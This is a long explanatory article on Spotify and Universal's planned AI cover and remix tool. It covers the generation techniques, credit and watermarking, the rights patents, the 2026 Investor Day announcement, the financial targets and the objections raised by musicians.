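Spotify has not disclosed how its tool works, and Music Business Worldwide noted that the May announcement did not describe the AI behind it. The company's other AI projects reveal little about the tool. Spotify bought Sonantic, which makes AI voices, in 2022, but has linked the purchase to its talking AI DJ, not to singing. Its Large Taste Model predicts what people want to hear. The October pledge does not rule out that another company supplied the music generator. Published research, however, shows the main ways to build such a tool.

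Suppose a fan picks a folk song in which a woman sings over an acoustic guitar. It lasts 200 seconds at 100 beats per minute, and the fan wants a dance version at 125. One method keeps the singer's voice and replaces everything else.

The program first separates the voice from the guitar, a step called source separation. A finished recording contains only the sum of the two, so a neural network estimates how much of the sound at each moment belongs to each. It learns to do this from songs whose separate tracks are available. Where the voice and guitar share frequencies, a wrong estimate can leave a trace of guitar behind the singer or make her voice sound watery. Universal could avoid this problem for some songs by giving Spotify the separate studio tracks.

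The program then speeds up the vocal by a quarter without raising its pitch, which shortens it to 160 seconds, and generates drums, bass and synthesisers to fit. This is called conditional generation, which means producing new audio with existing material, here the vocal, as a guide. VersBand, the system presented in *Versatile Framework for Song Generation with Prompt-based Control* (2025), made better songs when it received a real vocal than when it also generated the singing, because the real vocal gave it a more accurate melody and rhythm to follow. Adding a singer to an existing backing was harder because the notes in the backing do not line up with those a singer would use, and a guitar part does not show where a singer would pause between words.

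Last, the program mixes the parts, adjusting the loudness, tone and echo of each until they sound as if they belong together. A heavy beat can hide some of the faults left by source separation, so they are less noticeable in a dance version than in a quiet piano version of the same song. The result counts as a remix because it still contains the singer's actual voice.

### Rebuilding the song from its melody

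Another method discards all the sounds of the original and keeps only the tune and words. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this method in detail.

Qwen-Music first encodes the melody. It measures the pitch of the singer's voice 50 times a second, then replaces each group of eight measurements with their median. This reduces the 200-second folk song from 10,000 measurements to 1,250, removing vibrato and small ornaments but preserving the outline of the tune. The system also stores the pitches in relative form, so a new singer can use a different key or range.

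The lyrics enter separately as text, along with a description such as "house music, male baritone". A language model with three billion parameters takes the melody, lyrics and description and predicts a new song as a sequence of codes, much as a chatbot predicts words. Each second of music takes 25 codes, each chosen from a set of 32,768. That is 375 bits a second, compared with about 1.4 million for a CD. The codes can hold the lyrics, melody and harmony, but they lose most of the detail that makes a recording sound real. A third component generates detail to replace what was lost, using diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines it in steps. It produces stereo sound at slightly better than CD resolution.

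Because the words are plain text, the fan could rewrite them. The output contains none of the sounds on the original record, so it is closer to a cover than a remix. A company that offered it without a licence would still have to copy the recording to extract the melody.

The Qwen Team tested covers of AI-generated songs and of real popular songs. On the AI-generated songs, Qwen-Music preserved the melodies more accurately than Suno's versions 5 and 5.5 or MiniMax Cover, a Chinese rival. On the popular songs, which are closer to what Spotify plans to offer, it beat MiniMax Cover on most measures. Accuracy of this kind does not guarantee a good cover, because much of the appeal of a folk recording may lie in the slides and hesitations that the encoder deliberately removes.

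Separately from the cover tests, the team had professional raters compare pairs of songs without knowing which system had made them. The raters preferred Qwen-Music to MiniMax Music 2.6 in 66.7% of votes and to Suno 5.5 in 50.3%, which is effectively a tie.

### What people can already run at home

In February 2026, the month Söderström told investors that Spotify's technology was ready, researchers at ACE Studio and StepFun described an open model with many of the same functions. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can make covers, regenerate a single passage of a song, extract one instrument from a recording, or add new ones. To make a cover, the model reduces the original to five codes a second, which keep the melody and rhythm, and generates new voices and instruments around them.

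Gong and colleagues scored the model on new songs, not on covers:

| | Udio 1.5 | Suno 5 | ACE-Step 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.15 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Naturalness | 3.86 | 4.56 | 4.59 |
| Match to the requested style | 34.9 | 46.8 | 39.1 |
| Match to the requested lyrics | 24.8 | 34.2 | 26.3 |

Higher scores are better. ACE-Step matched Suno on how the music sounded but was worse at following instructions. Listeners in blind tests placed it between Suno 4.5 and Suno 5. Following instructions matters a good deal for a remix tool, since a fan who gets the wrong style will have to try again.

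The first version had a more basic problem with reliability. *ACE-Step* (2025) acknowledges that users might need several attempts to get a good result. Repeated attempts are quick with the later model, which can produce a song in under ten seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2020, and in under two seconds on a data-centre chip. Spotify's computing cost per track could therefore be low, depending on the model it uses.

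Adding covers to an existing generator may not take much work either. The first version of ACE-Step did not offer covers. *SongEcho* (2026) presents a system that keeps a song's vocal melody while generating new vocals and backing. As one point of comparison, the paper trained ACE-Step to follow a melody, using 32,000 steps of 12 samples each. ACE-Step 1.5 trained on about 20 million samples in its first phase alone.

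All this makes Söderström's claim about the technology easy to believe. But Spotify cannot count on the technology to attract customers, because a fan with a gaming computer can already make covers for free. Spotify would be selling convenience, permission and a place where other people can hear the covers.

### Another singer's voice

The same fan might instead keep the guitar and ask to hear the folk song in a famous baritone's voice. After source separation, the program uses voice conversion. It analyses the isolated vocal as a sequence of speech sounds, a pitch curve and a timbre, which is what makes two voices sound different on the same note. It keeps the speech sounds and the pitch curve, which it may shift down an octave, and replaces the timbre with the baritone's. Then it mixes the new vocal with the original guitar.

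The program needs only a few examples of the baritone's voice. Gong and colleagues trained ACE-Step 1.5 to imitate a timbre from 30 seconds of reference audio, and users can adapt the model to a particular style with a few songs. Any established singer has recorded far more than that, so withholding recordings would do little to protect a star from imitation.

The converted vocal has the baritone's tone but the woman's timing, breaths and phrasing. A model that generates the whole performance can change the phrasing too, but the new phrasing comes from patterns in its training data. The baritone hasn't decided how to sing the song in either case. A fan might not care, but an artist who has spent decades developing their phrasing might.

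This version also needs more permissions than the dance track, because two singers now have an interest in it. The woman's voice has been removed from her own record, and the baritone appears to sing a song he never recorded.

### Why a known song is easier to credit

A fan who makes either version in Spotify's app first has to choose the folk song. Spotify can store that choice with the new track and look up who owns the recording and the underlying song, without having to analyse the audio. If the dance version gets 10,000 plays, Spotify knows they are all plays of a derivative of that recording.

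A song made from a typed description has no such starting point. The most direct way to measure a recording's influence on it would be to retrain the model without that recording and compare the results. Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings, so doing this for each one would take tens of millions of training runs. Any practical method therefore has to estimate the influence.

Even a perfect test could give strange results. Suppose the training data includes a thousand similar folk songs. Removing any one would change almost nothing, so each would appear to deserve almost no money. But removing all of them might leave the model unable to write a folk song. Someone would still have to decide how much the group is worth and how to divide the payment among the songs.

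Derivatives don't completely avoid this problem. The model that made the drums for the fan's dance track was trained on other people's dance records, and paying the folk singer doesn't compensate the drummers and producers who made them. Outsiders can't know whether those musicians consented unless Spotify discloses its training data.

Knowing which song a fan used also doesn't settle how to divide the money. In the baritone version, the songwriter supplied the tune, the woman supplied the phrasing, her label owns the guitar recording and the baritone supplied his tone. The audio doesn't show what percentage each should get. Söderström's "who should get paid what" combines a technical question with a commercial one, and for derivatives the technical one is much easier.

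### What watermarks and fingerprints can prove

Spotify's records are of little help once someone captures a track from the app and posts it elsewhere, but a watermark can link the copy to its record. The generator adds a faint signal to the audio that software can detect but listeners should not notice. One common method, spread spectrum, spreads the signal across many frequencies so that damage to some of them does not erase it. The signal can carry an identification number, and 32 bits can number more than four billion tracks. Anyone with the right detector and access to Spotify's records could then find out which song the fan had used.

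A watermark shows that the artist agreed only if it leads to a reliable record of that agreement. Music without a detectable watermark may still be AI-made, because compressing the file, changing its speed or recording it through a speaker can damage the signal. Open models are a bigger problem, because a person who runs one at home can leave the watermark out.

Fingerprinting does not depend on the generator. Software such as YouTube's Content ID calculates a compact description of a recording's sound and compares it with a database of known recordings. Because the fan's dance track contains the original vocal, a fingerprint that tolerates changes in speed could identify it. A cover that Qwen-Music rebuilt from the melody contains none of the original sounds, so an ordinary fingerprint would probably miss it. A program that compares melodies could recognise the song, but could not determine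 whether the performers were human. Neither kind of match shows whether the uploader had a licence.

Small error rates matter when a service checks many tracks. If musicians uploaded 100,000 recordings a day, a detector that wrongly flagged one human recording in 10,000 would make ten such errors every day. A platform that removes music automatically would need a way for those musicians to appeal.

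### The Universal-linked patents

Universal has been helping develop a system that combines watermarks with artists' consent and payment. In July 2025, it announced a partnership with Liquidax Capital, a firm that manages and invests in patents. The two formed Music IP Holdings to license the technology. Music IP Holdings owns the patents described here, but three employees of Universal's businesses are among the inventors, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Inside the UMG-backed patent portfolio targeting AI music derivatives* (2026).

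The first patent dates from June 2025. In *Pop Stars, Patents and Policing Derivative Works*, the patent specialist Iain Russell calls the invention an "artist-approval machine". A user asks an AI to transform a song, and a machine-learning model scores the result against the song owner's preferences. If the score is high enough, the system adds a watermark and releases the track. A server then controls how people can use it. The owner can withdraw permission for an existing track by letting its watermark expire.

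A second patent, from September 2025, adds a check before the AI generates anything. In its example, a vegetarian artist does not want her voice or style used in songs about eating meat, and her label records this preference. If a fan asks for a song about barbecue, the first check rejects the request. If the fan asks for a song about summer and the AI writes a verse about sausages, a second check catches it after the song is generated. The system can then report what went wrong so that the fan can try again.

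This patent also covers the baritone version of the folk song. A user can replace the lead vocal on a recording with the voice of another artist who has consented, and choosing the voice triggers payment to both singers. A smart contract, a program that pays automatically when certain conditions are met, divides the revenue each time a streaming service verifies the track's identifier.

The system depends on other companies' cooperation to control tracks that leave the service. Streaming services, social networks and distributors might have to agree by contract to scan uploads for the watermark and follow the rules it carries. The patent also describes an option to limit playback to an approved service, which is essentially Universal's walled garden.

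The patents are less clear about whose approval counts. The second one refers to a "content authority", which can be an artist, a company or a rights management organisation, so a label could run the system on its own preferences. Two applications published in February 2026 describe a model that uses past licensing decisions and other evidence to predict whether an owner would approve a request. Music Business Worldwide's *How will the major labels overcome the copyright threat from AI music* (2026) reports that the system could approve a derivative based on that prediction. This would save artists who have opted in and set clear rules from making a lot of tedious decisions, but if an artist has never answered, the approval would be a guess and would not meet the promise of choice that Spotify made in October 2025.

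The same applications describe prices and approval criteria that change with demand. Demand-based criteria fit badly with the vegetarian example, since an artist's objection to meat presumably does not depend on demand. The applications also describe a program that searches the internet for unlicensed derivatives and can offer the uploader a licence or send a legal demand to stop. A patent application shows what its inventors want to control, but it does not show that the system works, and companies often claim more than they build.

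Music IP Holdings unveiled its portfolio in August 2026. It had more than 24 patents and another 50 pending, and its first two licensees were Udio and GRAI, a start-up building a social streaming service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG-backed Music IP Holdings unveils AI music patent portfolio*. The patents also cover open systems, in which watermarked tracks can move between platforms, so Universal's partner can earn money from the approach Universal has argued against. RightsTech's *UMG-backed Music IP Holdings unveils AI music patent portfolio* (2026) adds that Universal and its artists will be able to use the patents against unlicensed AI services. The second patent does not mention Spotify, which was not one of the two licensees named in August.

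## 21 May 2026: the announcement and Spotify's Investor Day

Spotify and Universal published their joint statement on 21 May 2026, the day of Spotify's third Investor Day, an occasional event where executives explain their plans to shareholders and analysts. Three months earlier, Gustav Söderström had said the lack of a "rights framework" was holding up the tool, and Spotify could now say that it had one with the largest label. The statement has five paragraphs, two of which are quotations from chief executives. Much of the other detail came from Charlie Hellman's presentation in New York and from reporters who contacted Spotify.

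### The promises in the statement

The agreements cover recorded music and music publishing, so Spotify had both licences it needed from Universal. *Spotify is launching AI-generated remixes* (O'Brien, 2026), in The Verge, reported that Universal was the first company to sign up for the new service. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, in *Some Notes from Spotify's 2026 Investor Day* (2026), took this as a good sign for Spotify's bargaining power, because Spotify had not needed every label to launch. But Spotify had only announced the tool, not launched it. One label's catalogue may be enough to start selling it, though some of that label's hits would be missing because another publisher owned part of the song.

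Only Premium subscribers will be able to buy the tool. Hellman told investors that Premium users would "be able to try it out first", according to the captions of *Spotify Investor Day 2026* (2026), a video of the presentation. That may mean Spotify will offer it more widely later. Everyone on Spotify will be able to play the results, including the 483 million people on the free tier, who make up most of the potential audience for a fan's remix.

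The companies promised artists and songwriters an additional source of income "on top of what they already earn on Spotify". This does not guarantee that their total income will rise. For example, a singer who earns $10,000 a month from her recordings might gain $500 from fans' remixes but lose $800 because some listeners play them instead of the originals, leaving her with $300 less. Whether this could happen depends on which money pays for plays of remixes, and neither company explained that in May. The add-on fee is new money, but free users who play remixes do not pay it.

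Artists and songwriters will also "directly share in the value" of the covers and remixes, according to the statement. Spotify normally pays the label for a recording, and the label pays the artist under their contract, so direct payments to artists would be a change. The companies did not say whether they meant direct payments or what share Universal would keep.

Alex Norström summed up the plan as "consent, credit, and compensation", but only for "the artists and songwriters that take part". That promise does not clearly cover a drummer who played on the original record, and he may have no say in whether the singer takes part.

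"Credit" got the least explanation of the three words. A remix that keeps the original vocal can list the singer. If the tool generates a new vocal in her style, listing her as the performer would be inaccurate, but leaving her out would hide whose work the fan had used.

### Did artists have to opt in or opt out?

The terms "opt in" and "opt out" do not appear in the joint statement, and reporters disagreed about which the companies meant. Music Business Worldwide reported that participation would be opt-in, as did Engadget's *Spotify and Universal are building an AI tool for covers and remixes* (2026), which attributed the rule to Spotify. But O'Brien wrote that artists would "be able to opt out". Graves (2026), in *Spotify and UMG Sign Licensing Deal to Allow for AI-Generated Covers*, described a choice "to opt out or participate", which could mean either.

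The choice between an opt-in and an opt-out rule matters most for artists who never answer. Their songs would stay out of the tool under an opt-in rule, but an opt-out rule would let Universal include its whole catalogue and remove songs when somebody objected, so users could remix the work of a singer who had missed an email. The word "participating" could describe artists under either rule.

The opt-in reports are more convincing. Engadget's report came from Spotify, and an opt-in rule fits the company's October 2025 pledge that artists would choose "if and how" to take part. Spotify was also still short of artists in late 2026, which would be hard to explain if artists were included unless they opted out.

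The word "how" in that pledge also matters. A singer might welcome dance remixes of her records but refuse to let fans put her voice on other people's songs. The companies did not say in May whether she could accept one and refuse the other, or whether all of a song's writers must agree.

### "Artist-centric" and "responsible AI"

Lucian Grainge called the project "firmly artist-centric, rooted in responsible AI". The companies did not define either term. eWeek's *Spotify, UMG Deal Sets Up Paid AI Music Remix Tool* treats such language as the companies' framing until they disclose the royalty formula, the revenue split and how participation works.

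Some of the promises are specific enough for outsiders to test after launch. The companies will have broken their word if the tool includes a song whose singer never agreed, or if participating artists find no separate payment for remixes in their royalty accounts. Neither test shows whether the payment is fair.

The law firm Manatt wrote about Universal's earlier partnerships with two AI companies in *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. It advised artists to consider their creative controls before opting in, and to keep watching how their priorities change. It also asked how much of the revenue would reach artists and whether they would get transparent reporting. Artists could check the "artist-centric" claim if it meant a published minimum share for them, or a report of how many remixes fans had made of each song and what those remixes earned.

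Letting artists withdraw later would be harder to arrange. If an artist left after fans had made 10,000 remixes of her songs, Spotify could delete them all, which would annoy customers who had paid to make them. It could instead keep them and block new ones, but then remixes she no longer wanted would remain. The May statement has no rule for existing remixes when an artist withdraws.

"Responsible AI" is even vaguer. It could mean that Spotify uses only a music model trained with the permission of the recordings' owners, that the tool labels its output as AI-made, or that it blocks racist lyrics in a singer's voice. Spotify could state any of these as a rule and let an auditor check it, but the two companies committed to none of them on 21 May.

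### What the companies left out

Perez (2026) wrote in the TechCrunch article *Spotify and Universal Music strike deal allowing fan-made AI covers and remixes* that the companies had not given a price or launch date, or said which Universal artists had agreed.

| Not disclosed | The closest the companies came to an answer |
|---|---|
| Price | An extra charge on top of Premium, which costs $12.99 a month for one person in the United States |
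| Launch date | None |
| Artists | "Participating artists and songwriters", without names |
| Revenue split | Artists and songwriters will share in the value |
| AI model | "Generative AI technology" |
| Training data and rights | Nothing |
| Whether tracks can leave Spotify | A reference to covers and remixes "on the Spotify platform" |

The announcement didn't include a price, but companies often announce a product before setting one. The Financial Times later reported that Spotify was considering $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide. The announcement also didn't name any participating artists, which mattered more because the artists determine what a customer would be buying. Universal's artists include Taylor Swift, Ariana Grande, Drake and Billie Eilish (Singh, 2026, *Spotify Strikes Deal With Universal Music*), and a remix tool without any of them would be much less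 attractive. The companies may have had no famous names to announce, or they may have been saving them for the launch.

Hellman named no supplier for the remix tool, but Spotify did name one for another product it presented that day. Owen Smith, its head of audiobooks, announced a tool that lets self-published authors turn their books into audio with synthetic voices, and he named ElevenLabs as the supplier. Söderström said that Spotify preferred to buy general language models from other companies instead of building them, but it is unclear from this who built its music generator.

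Because the companies said nothing about training, it is unclear whether musicians who decline to take part could still have recordings in the training data. Spotify's head of engineering, Niklas Gustavsson, told investors that the AI system that personalises Spotify ran on what the company believed was the world's largest "licensed audio and taste data set". But a licence to stream or recommend a song does not necessarily allow a company to train a music generator on it.

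Hellman said that fans would "create" and "share", which leaves open whether they could export their covers and remixes. Sharing could mean sending a friend a link that opens in Spotify or posting an audio file on TikTok. A link would fit both Universal's preference for walled gardens and the reference to the Spotify platform, but the companies did not rule out downloads.

### From access to generation

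At the end of Investor Day, Söderström described Spotify's history in three stages, "first access, then personalization, now generation" (Spotify, 2026). The remix tool belongs to the third stage.

When Spotify launched in 2008, piracy was destroying the music business, and the company offered legal access to a huge catalogue. Competitors then licensed much the same catalogue, and some had the advantage of making the phones people listened on. Spotify responded by personalising its service. It had begun investing in machine learning in 2013, and it used the playlists people made and the songs they skipped to build features such as Discover Weekly, a weekly selection of unfamiliar music. In the third stage, after access and personalisation, Spotify makes something new when a user asks for it.

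Gustavsson's technical reason for the change was that language models let listeners explain their reactions to songs. Streaming services used to have a "wide down link" and a narrow uplink. They could send a listener millions of songs, but the listener could respond only by skipping, saving or liking one, and the service had to guess why. Someone who skips a sad song may dislike the singer, or may just be on a treadmill.

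Spotify also has a commercial reason for the deal. "Every streaming service has the same music," said Rene Volker, who runs Spotify's live events business, as he introduced a ticketing feature that rivals lack. AI remixes could also set Spotify apart, but only while rivals have nothing similar. The companies did not describe the licences as exclusive, and Universal already had an agreement with Udio.

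Hellman compared AI remixes with piracy. He said things were "starting to feel like the Wild West", with a surge of covers and remixes and no system for paying the people who made the originals. Spotify had beaten piracy with a legal service that was better than the illegal one, and he thought it could do the same to "today's rogue alternatives".

The comparison is reasonable for convenience, since most people would rather press a button than install software. It works less well for the catalogue. Spotify could compete with piracy because it eventually had nearly every song people wanted, but an opt-in remix tool will have gaps for as long as some artists refuse. Fans who want to remix those artists' songs will have to look elsewhere, and unlicensed software has no such gaps.

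### The Large Taste Model

Spotify wants to build much of this third stage on its Large Taste Model, formerly called its large personalization model. Söderström argued that knowledge such as the capital of Texas is available from any good language model and hardly changes. People's tastes change all the time, and Spotify has records of them that other companies can't buy.

Söderström described four kinds of data:

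- **Behaviour:** what people play, skip, save and search for, over many years.
- **Metadata:** descriptions of the hundreds of millions of items in the catalogue, some of which Spotify licenses or buys.
- **Creator data:** information from the tools that musicians, authors, podcasters and their companies use, including corrections they make to their own credits.
- **Culture:** news of what is happening outside Spotify, such as who has just won an award.

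Gustavsson explained that Spotify takes an existing model and trains it further on the company's data, a process called continued pre-training. Every track, artist and podcast gets its own token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. During training, each token comes to represent what the item is and how people respond to it. A listening history then works roughly like a sentence, and the model can continue it with another song. Because the model also handles ordinary words, a user can change the result by typing "something calmer".

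Spotify collects 3.4 trillion "taste signals" a day, 43% more than at the start of 2026. That is nearly 4,500 a day for each of its 761 million monthly users. Spotify didn't define a signal, but this is far more than the number of buttons anyone presses in a music app, so the count must include many small events that the software logs automatically. The total is a poor measure of how much Spotify knows about anyone's taste.

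In the reported results, people saved 9% more of the songs that Autoplay chose after their own selection ended, podcast discovery from the home screen improved by 9%, and interaction with messages from Spotify's AI DJ rose by nearly 20%.

Spotify gave no baselines for these figures. If listeners had been saving one in every 100 Autoplay songs, a 9% increase would raise that to 1.09 in every 100. Spotify also didn't say how long the gains lasted, how many people were involved, or whether it had randomly assigned some users to keep the old system for comparison. If not, a redesigned button or a popular new album could account for some of the increase.

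Söderström said the gains had "real implications for retention and lifetime value", meaning how long customers stay and how much profit each one brings. None of the three figures measures either. People might save more songs and still cancel just as often. He added that nearly a quarter of American Premium users tried the newer AI features every month. That is a sign of real interest, but the subscription includes those features at no extra cost.

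None of this is evidence about AI remixes. A model that correctly predicts a listener would enjoy a bossa nova version of a song may still be unable to generate it. But if fans make millions of remixes, the Large Taste Model could matter a great deal in choosing which ones other people hear. Those choices would affect which artists earn money from the tool and how often listeners hear remixes instead of original recordings.

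### Why the remix tool needs permission and a playlist does not

Several of the products Spotify showed investors let people describe what they want to hear. Most of them are much easier to launch than the remix tool because they don't alter existing songs.

With Prompted Playlists, a user types a request and receives a list of songs. The system can draw on current events and almost 20 years of the user's listening. One user asked for a playlist with "main character energy" every Monday morning. The songs are ordinary recordings that Spotify already has the right to stream, and each play earns the usual royalty.

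Personal Podcasts generate new audio. Maya Prohovnik, who runs podcast products, showed a daily briefing about technology and events near her home in the Hudson Valley. She had also uploaded a document and her earlier notes for a work meeting, which Spotify turned into a short programme for her commute. Premium subscribers will get monthly credits for making these podcasts and can buy more. With the user's permission, a separate desktop app called Studio by Spotify Labs can read a calendar and an inbox, use a web browser and save the audio it makes to the user's Spotify library. Spotify planned to release a test version of the app soon in more than 20 countries.

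A private briefing made from someone's own calendar needs no permission from a singer or publisher, so Spotify did not have to negotiate with Universal before offering one. A briefing could still raise a rights problem if it repeated too much of a newspaper article. Spotify's audiobook tool avoids the permission problem because the self-published author who asks for the recording usually owns the book.

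The remix tool uses songs that belong to other people and makes the results available to hundreds of millions of listeners, so Spotify needs the rights holders' permission to sell it, even once the software is finished. Singh described it as the first tool that would let users produce AI content on Spotify, but Personal Podcasts needed fewer permissions and seemed likely to arrive sooner.

Spotify also announced running sessions that fall between a playlist and a remix. A user might request music for a 30-minute run at eight minutes a mile. Prohovnik said that Spotify would choose the songs, "stretch them to the exact right tempo", blend one into the next and add a coach's voice. Changing a recording's speed alters it, and under American law the owner of a recording controls alterations. Yet Prohovnik did not mention asking artists to opt in.

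Spotify's existing licences may allow the running feature to alter songs, or the labels may not mind. The altered song exists only while one person is running, and it doesn't become a new track that competes with the original for plays. If that is why the feature needs no special consent, remixes that only their maker could hear might have been easier to license than the public ones Spotify chose to offer.

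### Charging the keenest fans more

Spotify's executives repeatedly said that there was no "average user". They believe that willingness to pay follows a power law, in which a small number of people account for a large part of the total. In the United States, a student pays $6.99 a month and an individual subscriber pays $12.99. The executives believe some of those individual subscribers would pay much more.

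Their main evidence is Audiobooks+. Premium includes a monthly allowance of audiobook hours, and Spotify noticed that some listeners used all of it every month, so it began selling them extra hours. In less than a year, more than a million people had bought the add-on, and Spotify expected it to reach $100 million in annualised revenue in July, or roughly $8 a month per buyer. The co-chief executives admitted that they had expected a music add-on to come first.

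The figures show that some Premium subscribers will pay for an extra product. A million people is only about one in 290 of Spotify's subscribers, although audiobooks are available in just 22 countries. A million customers paying $4 to $5 a month for the remix tool would bring in $48 million to $60 million a year before Spotify paid the rights holders.

Spotify also had a much better idea of the demand for audiobooks, because it had set a limit and could count the people who reached it. It has no such count for AI remixes. People who want to finish a novel also know what they will get from another ten hours, while people who pay for remixes don't know how good they will be and may lose interest after making a few.

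Spotify reported that Audiobooks+ customers have lifetime values several times those of people with Premium alone. The people who buy extra hours were already the heaviest listeners, and many of them would probably have stayed anyway, so the difference doesn't show that selling add-ons makes customers stay longer. To measure the add-on's effect, Spotify would have to compare these buyers with equally heavy listeners who could not buy it.

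Another precedent is Premium Platinum, a plan Spotify started in India at a little over twice the standard price. Within a few months, more than 7% of Spotify's Indian subscribers had chosen it. This is a much higher share than Audiobooks+ has reached, but Platinum is a complete subscription rather than a single paid feature.

In *Spotify Investor Day 2026*, a note for the Finnish research firm Inderes, Jennel (2026) writes that investors had been expecting one expensive "super-premium" tier. The 2025 "Music Pro" plan would have been such a tier, but Spotify has now separated two of its features. The new ticketing service, Reserved, holds two tickets for an artist's most dedicated listeners and comes with ordinary Premium, while remixing will cost extra.

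Selling the remix tool as a separate add-on could make it easier to pay artists, because the whole fee would come from remixes. If a $6 package combined remixes with concert tickets and better sound, somebody would have to decide how much of the $6 came from remixes. But a separate tool has to attract customers by itself, without revenue from people who would buy the package for the tickets.

### The targets for 2030

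Spotify set four financial goals for 2030. Three are numerical targets, and the fourth is strong growth in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment.

| | 2025 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About €17 billion | Average growth in the mid-teens, in per cent a year |
| Gross margin | 32% | 35% to 40% |
| Operating margin | 12.8% | Above 20% |

Growth of 15% a year would double revenue in five years, to about €34 billion. Spotify also repeated larger ambitions with no deadline, including a billion subscribers and 100 billion in revenue. At 15% a year, revenue would not reach 100 billion until the late 2030s. The company expects a billion users before 2030, but that figure includes people who don't pay.

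The remix tool would contribute little to the revenue goal unless it sold far better than Audiobooks+. A million customers paying $5 a month would bring in about 0.3% of the extra €17 billion.

The remix tool could have more effect on Spotify's gross margin, the share of revenue that remains after the direct costs of its service. Spotify's largest direct cost is what it pays for music. Christian Luiga, the chief financial officer, told investors that add-ons would help to raise the margin on music. For that to happen, Spotify has to keep a larger share of the money from music add-ons than it keeps from subscriptions. Luiga was not referring to the remix tool in particular, and Spotify may plan other music add-ons with better margins. But if the tool is to help raise the margin, artists, songwriters and their companies will get a smaller share of its price than they get of a Premium subscription.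 They could still earn more in total, because listeners would pay the add-on fee on top of their subscription.

In April, Söderström had avoided a question about how derivatives would affect Spotify's margins. Jennel quotes management as now describing the economic effect of the Universal deal as "at least moderately neutral to accretive", where "accretive" means adding to profit. Spotify therefore seems not to expect to lose money on the tool, but management gave little indication of how much it expects to make.

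### Why the shares rose

Spotify's shares rose sharply that day, but reports differed on how far. Singh put the increase at about 16%, Invezz's *Why Spotify stock is surging 14% today* (2026) at 14%, and Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* at 13%. Jennel, writing the next day, after trading had closed, also gave 13%, so that is the best figure for the full day. The higher figures are probably based on prices from earlier in the session.

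Articles about the Universal deal often mentioned the rise in Spotify's share price, but a single day's price is not enough to tell how much the deal or any other announcement contributed. On the same day, investors also received the 2030 targets and heard about the Live Nation ticketing partnership and several AI products. They learned that a planned increase in spending would be temporary and cost about €200 million, and that Spotify expected to return spare cash to shareholders.

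The increase was also probably too large for the remix tool alone to explain. Figures from Jennel and Luiga imply that Spotify was worth around €80 billion before the event, so a 13% rise added about €10 billion. Even with a million customers, the tool would bring in around €50 million a year, and Spotify would have to pay rights holders out of that.

The deal could still have been worth more to investors than the tool's sales. Jennel considered it one of the most important announcements of the day because fear of AI-generated music had been holding down Spotify's share price. If people could get endless free remixes elsewhere, they might need Spotify less. An agreement with the largest label made it seem more likely that Spotify would profit from AI music instead of losing customers to it.

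Jennel nevertheless left his forecasts unchanged. He had already expected revenue to grow by 13.3% a year and the operating margin to reach 19% in 2030, slightly below Spotify's new targets.

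## From May 2026: the objections and Spotify's replies

Investors welcomed the plan more warmly than many musicians and listeners did, and within days Alex Norström was defending it to the Financial Times. The Irish Times carried the newspaper's report of the interview as *Spotify chief defends AI-generated music* (2026). Norström said there were "a lot of rogue attempts" at AI music, and that Spotify wanted to be "the one that's legal" and "the one that's controlled". He accepted that some of the hostility to AI was reasonable, given how much "slop" (low-quality AI material made in bulk) was online. He argued that Spotify's licences, recommendation system and checks on artists' identities would set its product apart.

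The Guardian summed this up as a claim that the tool was better than piracy and slop, in an article the Irish Examiner also ran as *Spotify boss defends move to AI-generated music*. Norström's published answers don't mention piracy, though Charlie Hellman had made that comparison on Investor Day. Even if the claim is true, a tool that pays artists could still leave musicians worse off than if Spotify had never built it.

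Listeners quickly complained on Reddit. *Spotify faces backlash over launch of paid Premium AI remix tool* (Ross, 2026) quotes one user who had left Spotify over its use of AI and another who thought the company was making music look too easy. These few comments can't show how many subscribers agree.

Musicians were more divided in Variety India's *Spotify’s AI Ambitions Divide Indian Musicians Over Creativity and Control* (2026). The producer Abhijit Vaghani pointed out that unauthorised AI covers are already everywhere and earn artists nothing. The singer Benny Dayal was uneasy about AI but thought keeping it within Spotify and Universal might not be a bad idea. Subir Malik, keyboardist of the rock band Parikrama, said using AI would be cheating his audience, and doubted anyone could control the technology for long. Varun Rajput, leader of the band Antariksh, saw little benefit for artists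 and thought 150,000 new songs a day were already too many.

### Crowding out other music

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for artists' copyright, told the Guardian that AI music was clearly better with consent than without it. But he expected remixes that other people can hear to flood Spotify and drown out other songs, which would push reluctant musicians into joining. He also rejected Norström's choice of comparison, arguing that people have limited time for music, so AI tracks take listening time away from songs made by people alone.

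Creative Bloq's *The Spotify AI remixing controversy is about more than just music* similarly argued in November that if remixable songs get more activity and more places on playlists, songs by artists who refuse to allow remixes could become harder to find.

Fans could make a lot of remixes. Norström told investors that the tool would allow "one song to become 10,000 songs". At that rate, just 1,000 songs would become ten million tracks. But a track that nobody plays takes no listeners from anyone, and most AI music gets few plays.

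In October 2026, the French streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day. These made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, usually because someone had used bots to collect royalties. If that rate still applied, real listening to AI tracks would be less than 0.5% of all streams on Deezer. Another service, Tidal, said in November that 43% of the tracks it had received over 90 days were wholly AI-generated, rising to more than 60% on one day (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*).

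Most of these tracks are probably new songs by unknown artists, so they are a poor guide to how people will treat licensed remixes of famous songs. People are unlikely to search for a song they've never heard of, but a search for "I Will Always Love You" could lead them to a fan's version. Deezer also keeps wholly AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces their share of listening. Anonymous uploaders can collect royalties from fake plays, but fans apparently won't earn royalties from their remixes, so fraud should be less of a problem with Spotify's tool.

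The sped-up and slowed-down songs that Pex counted are a closer comparison. A few reached tens of millions of streams, so an altered version of a known song can find a large audience. But those few are the biggest successes among more than a million tracks, which makes them weak evidence of how a typical remix performs.

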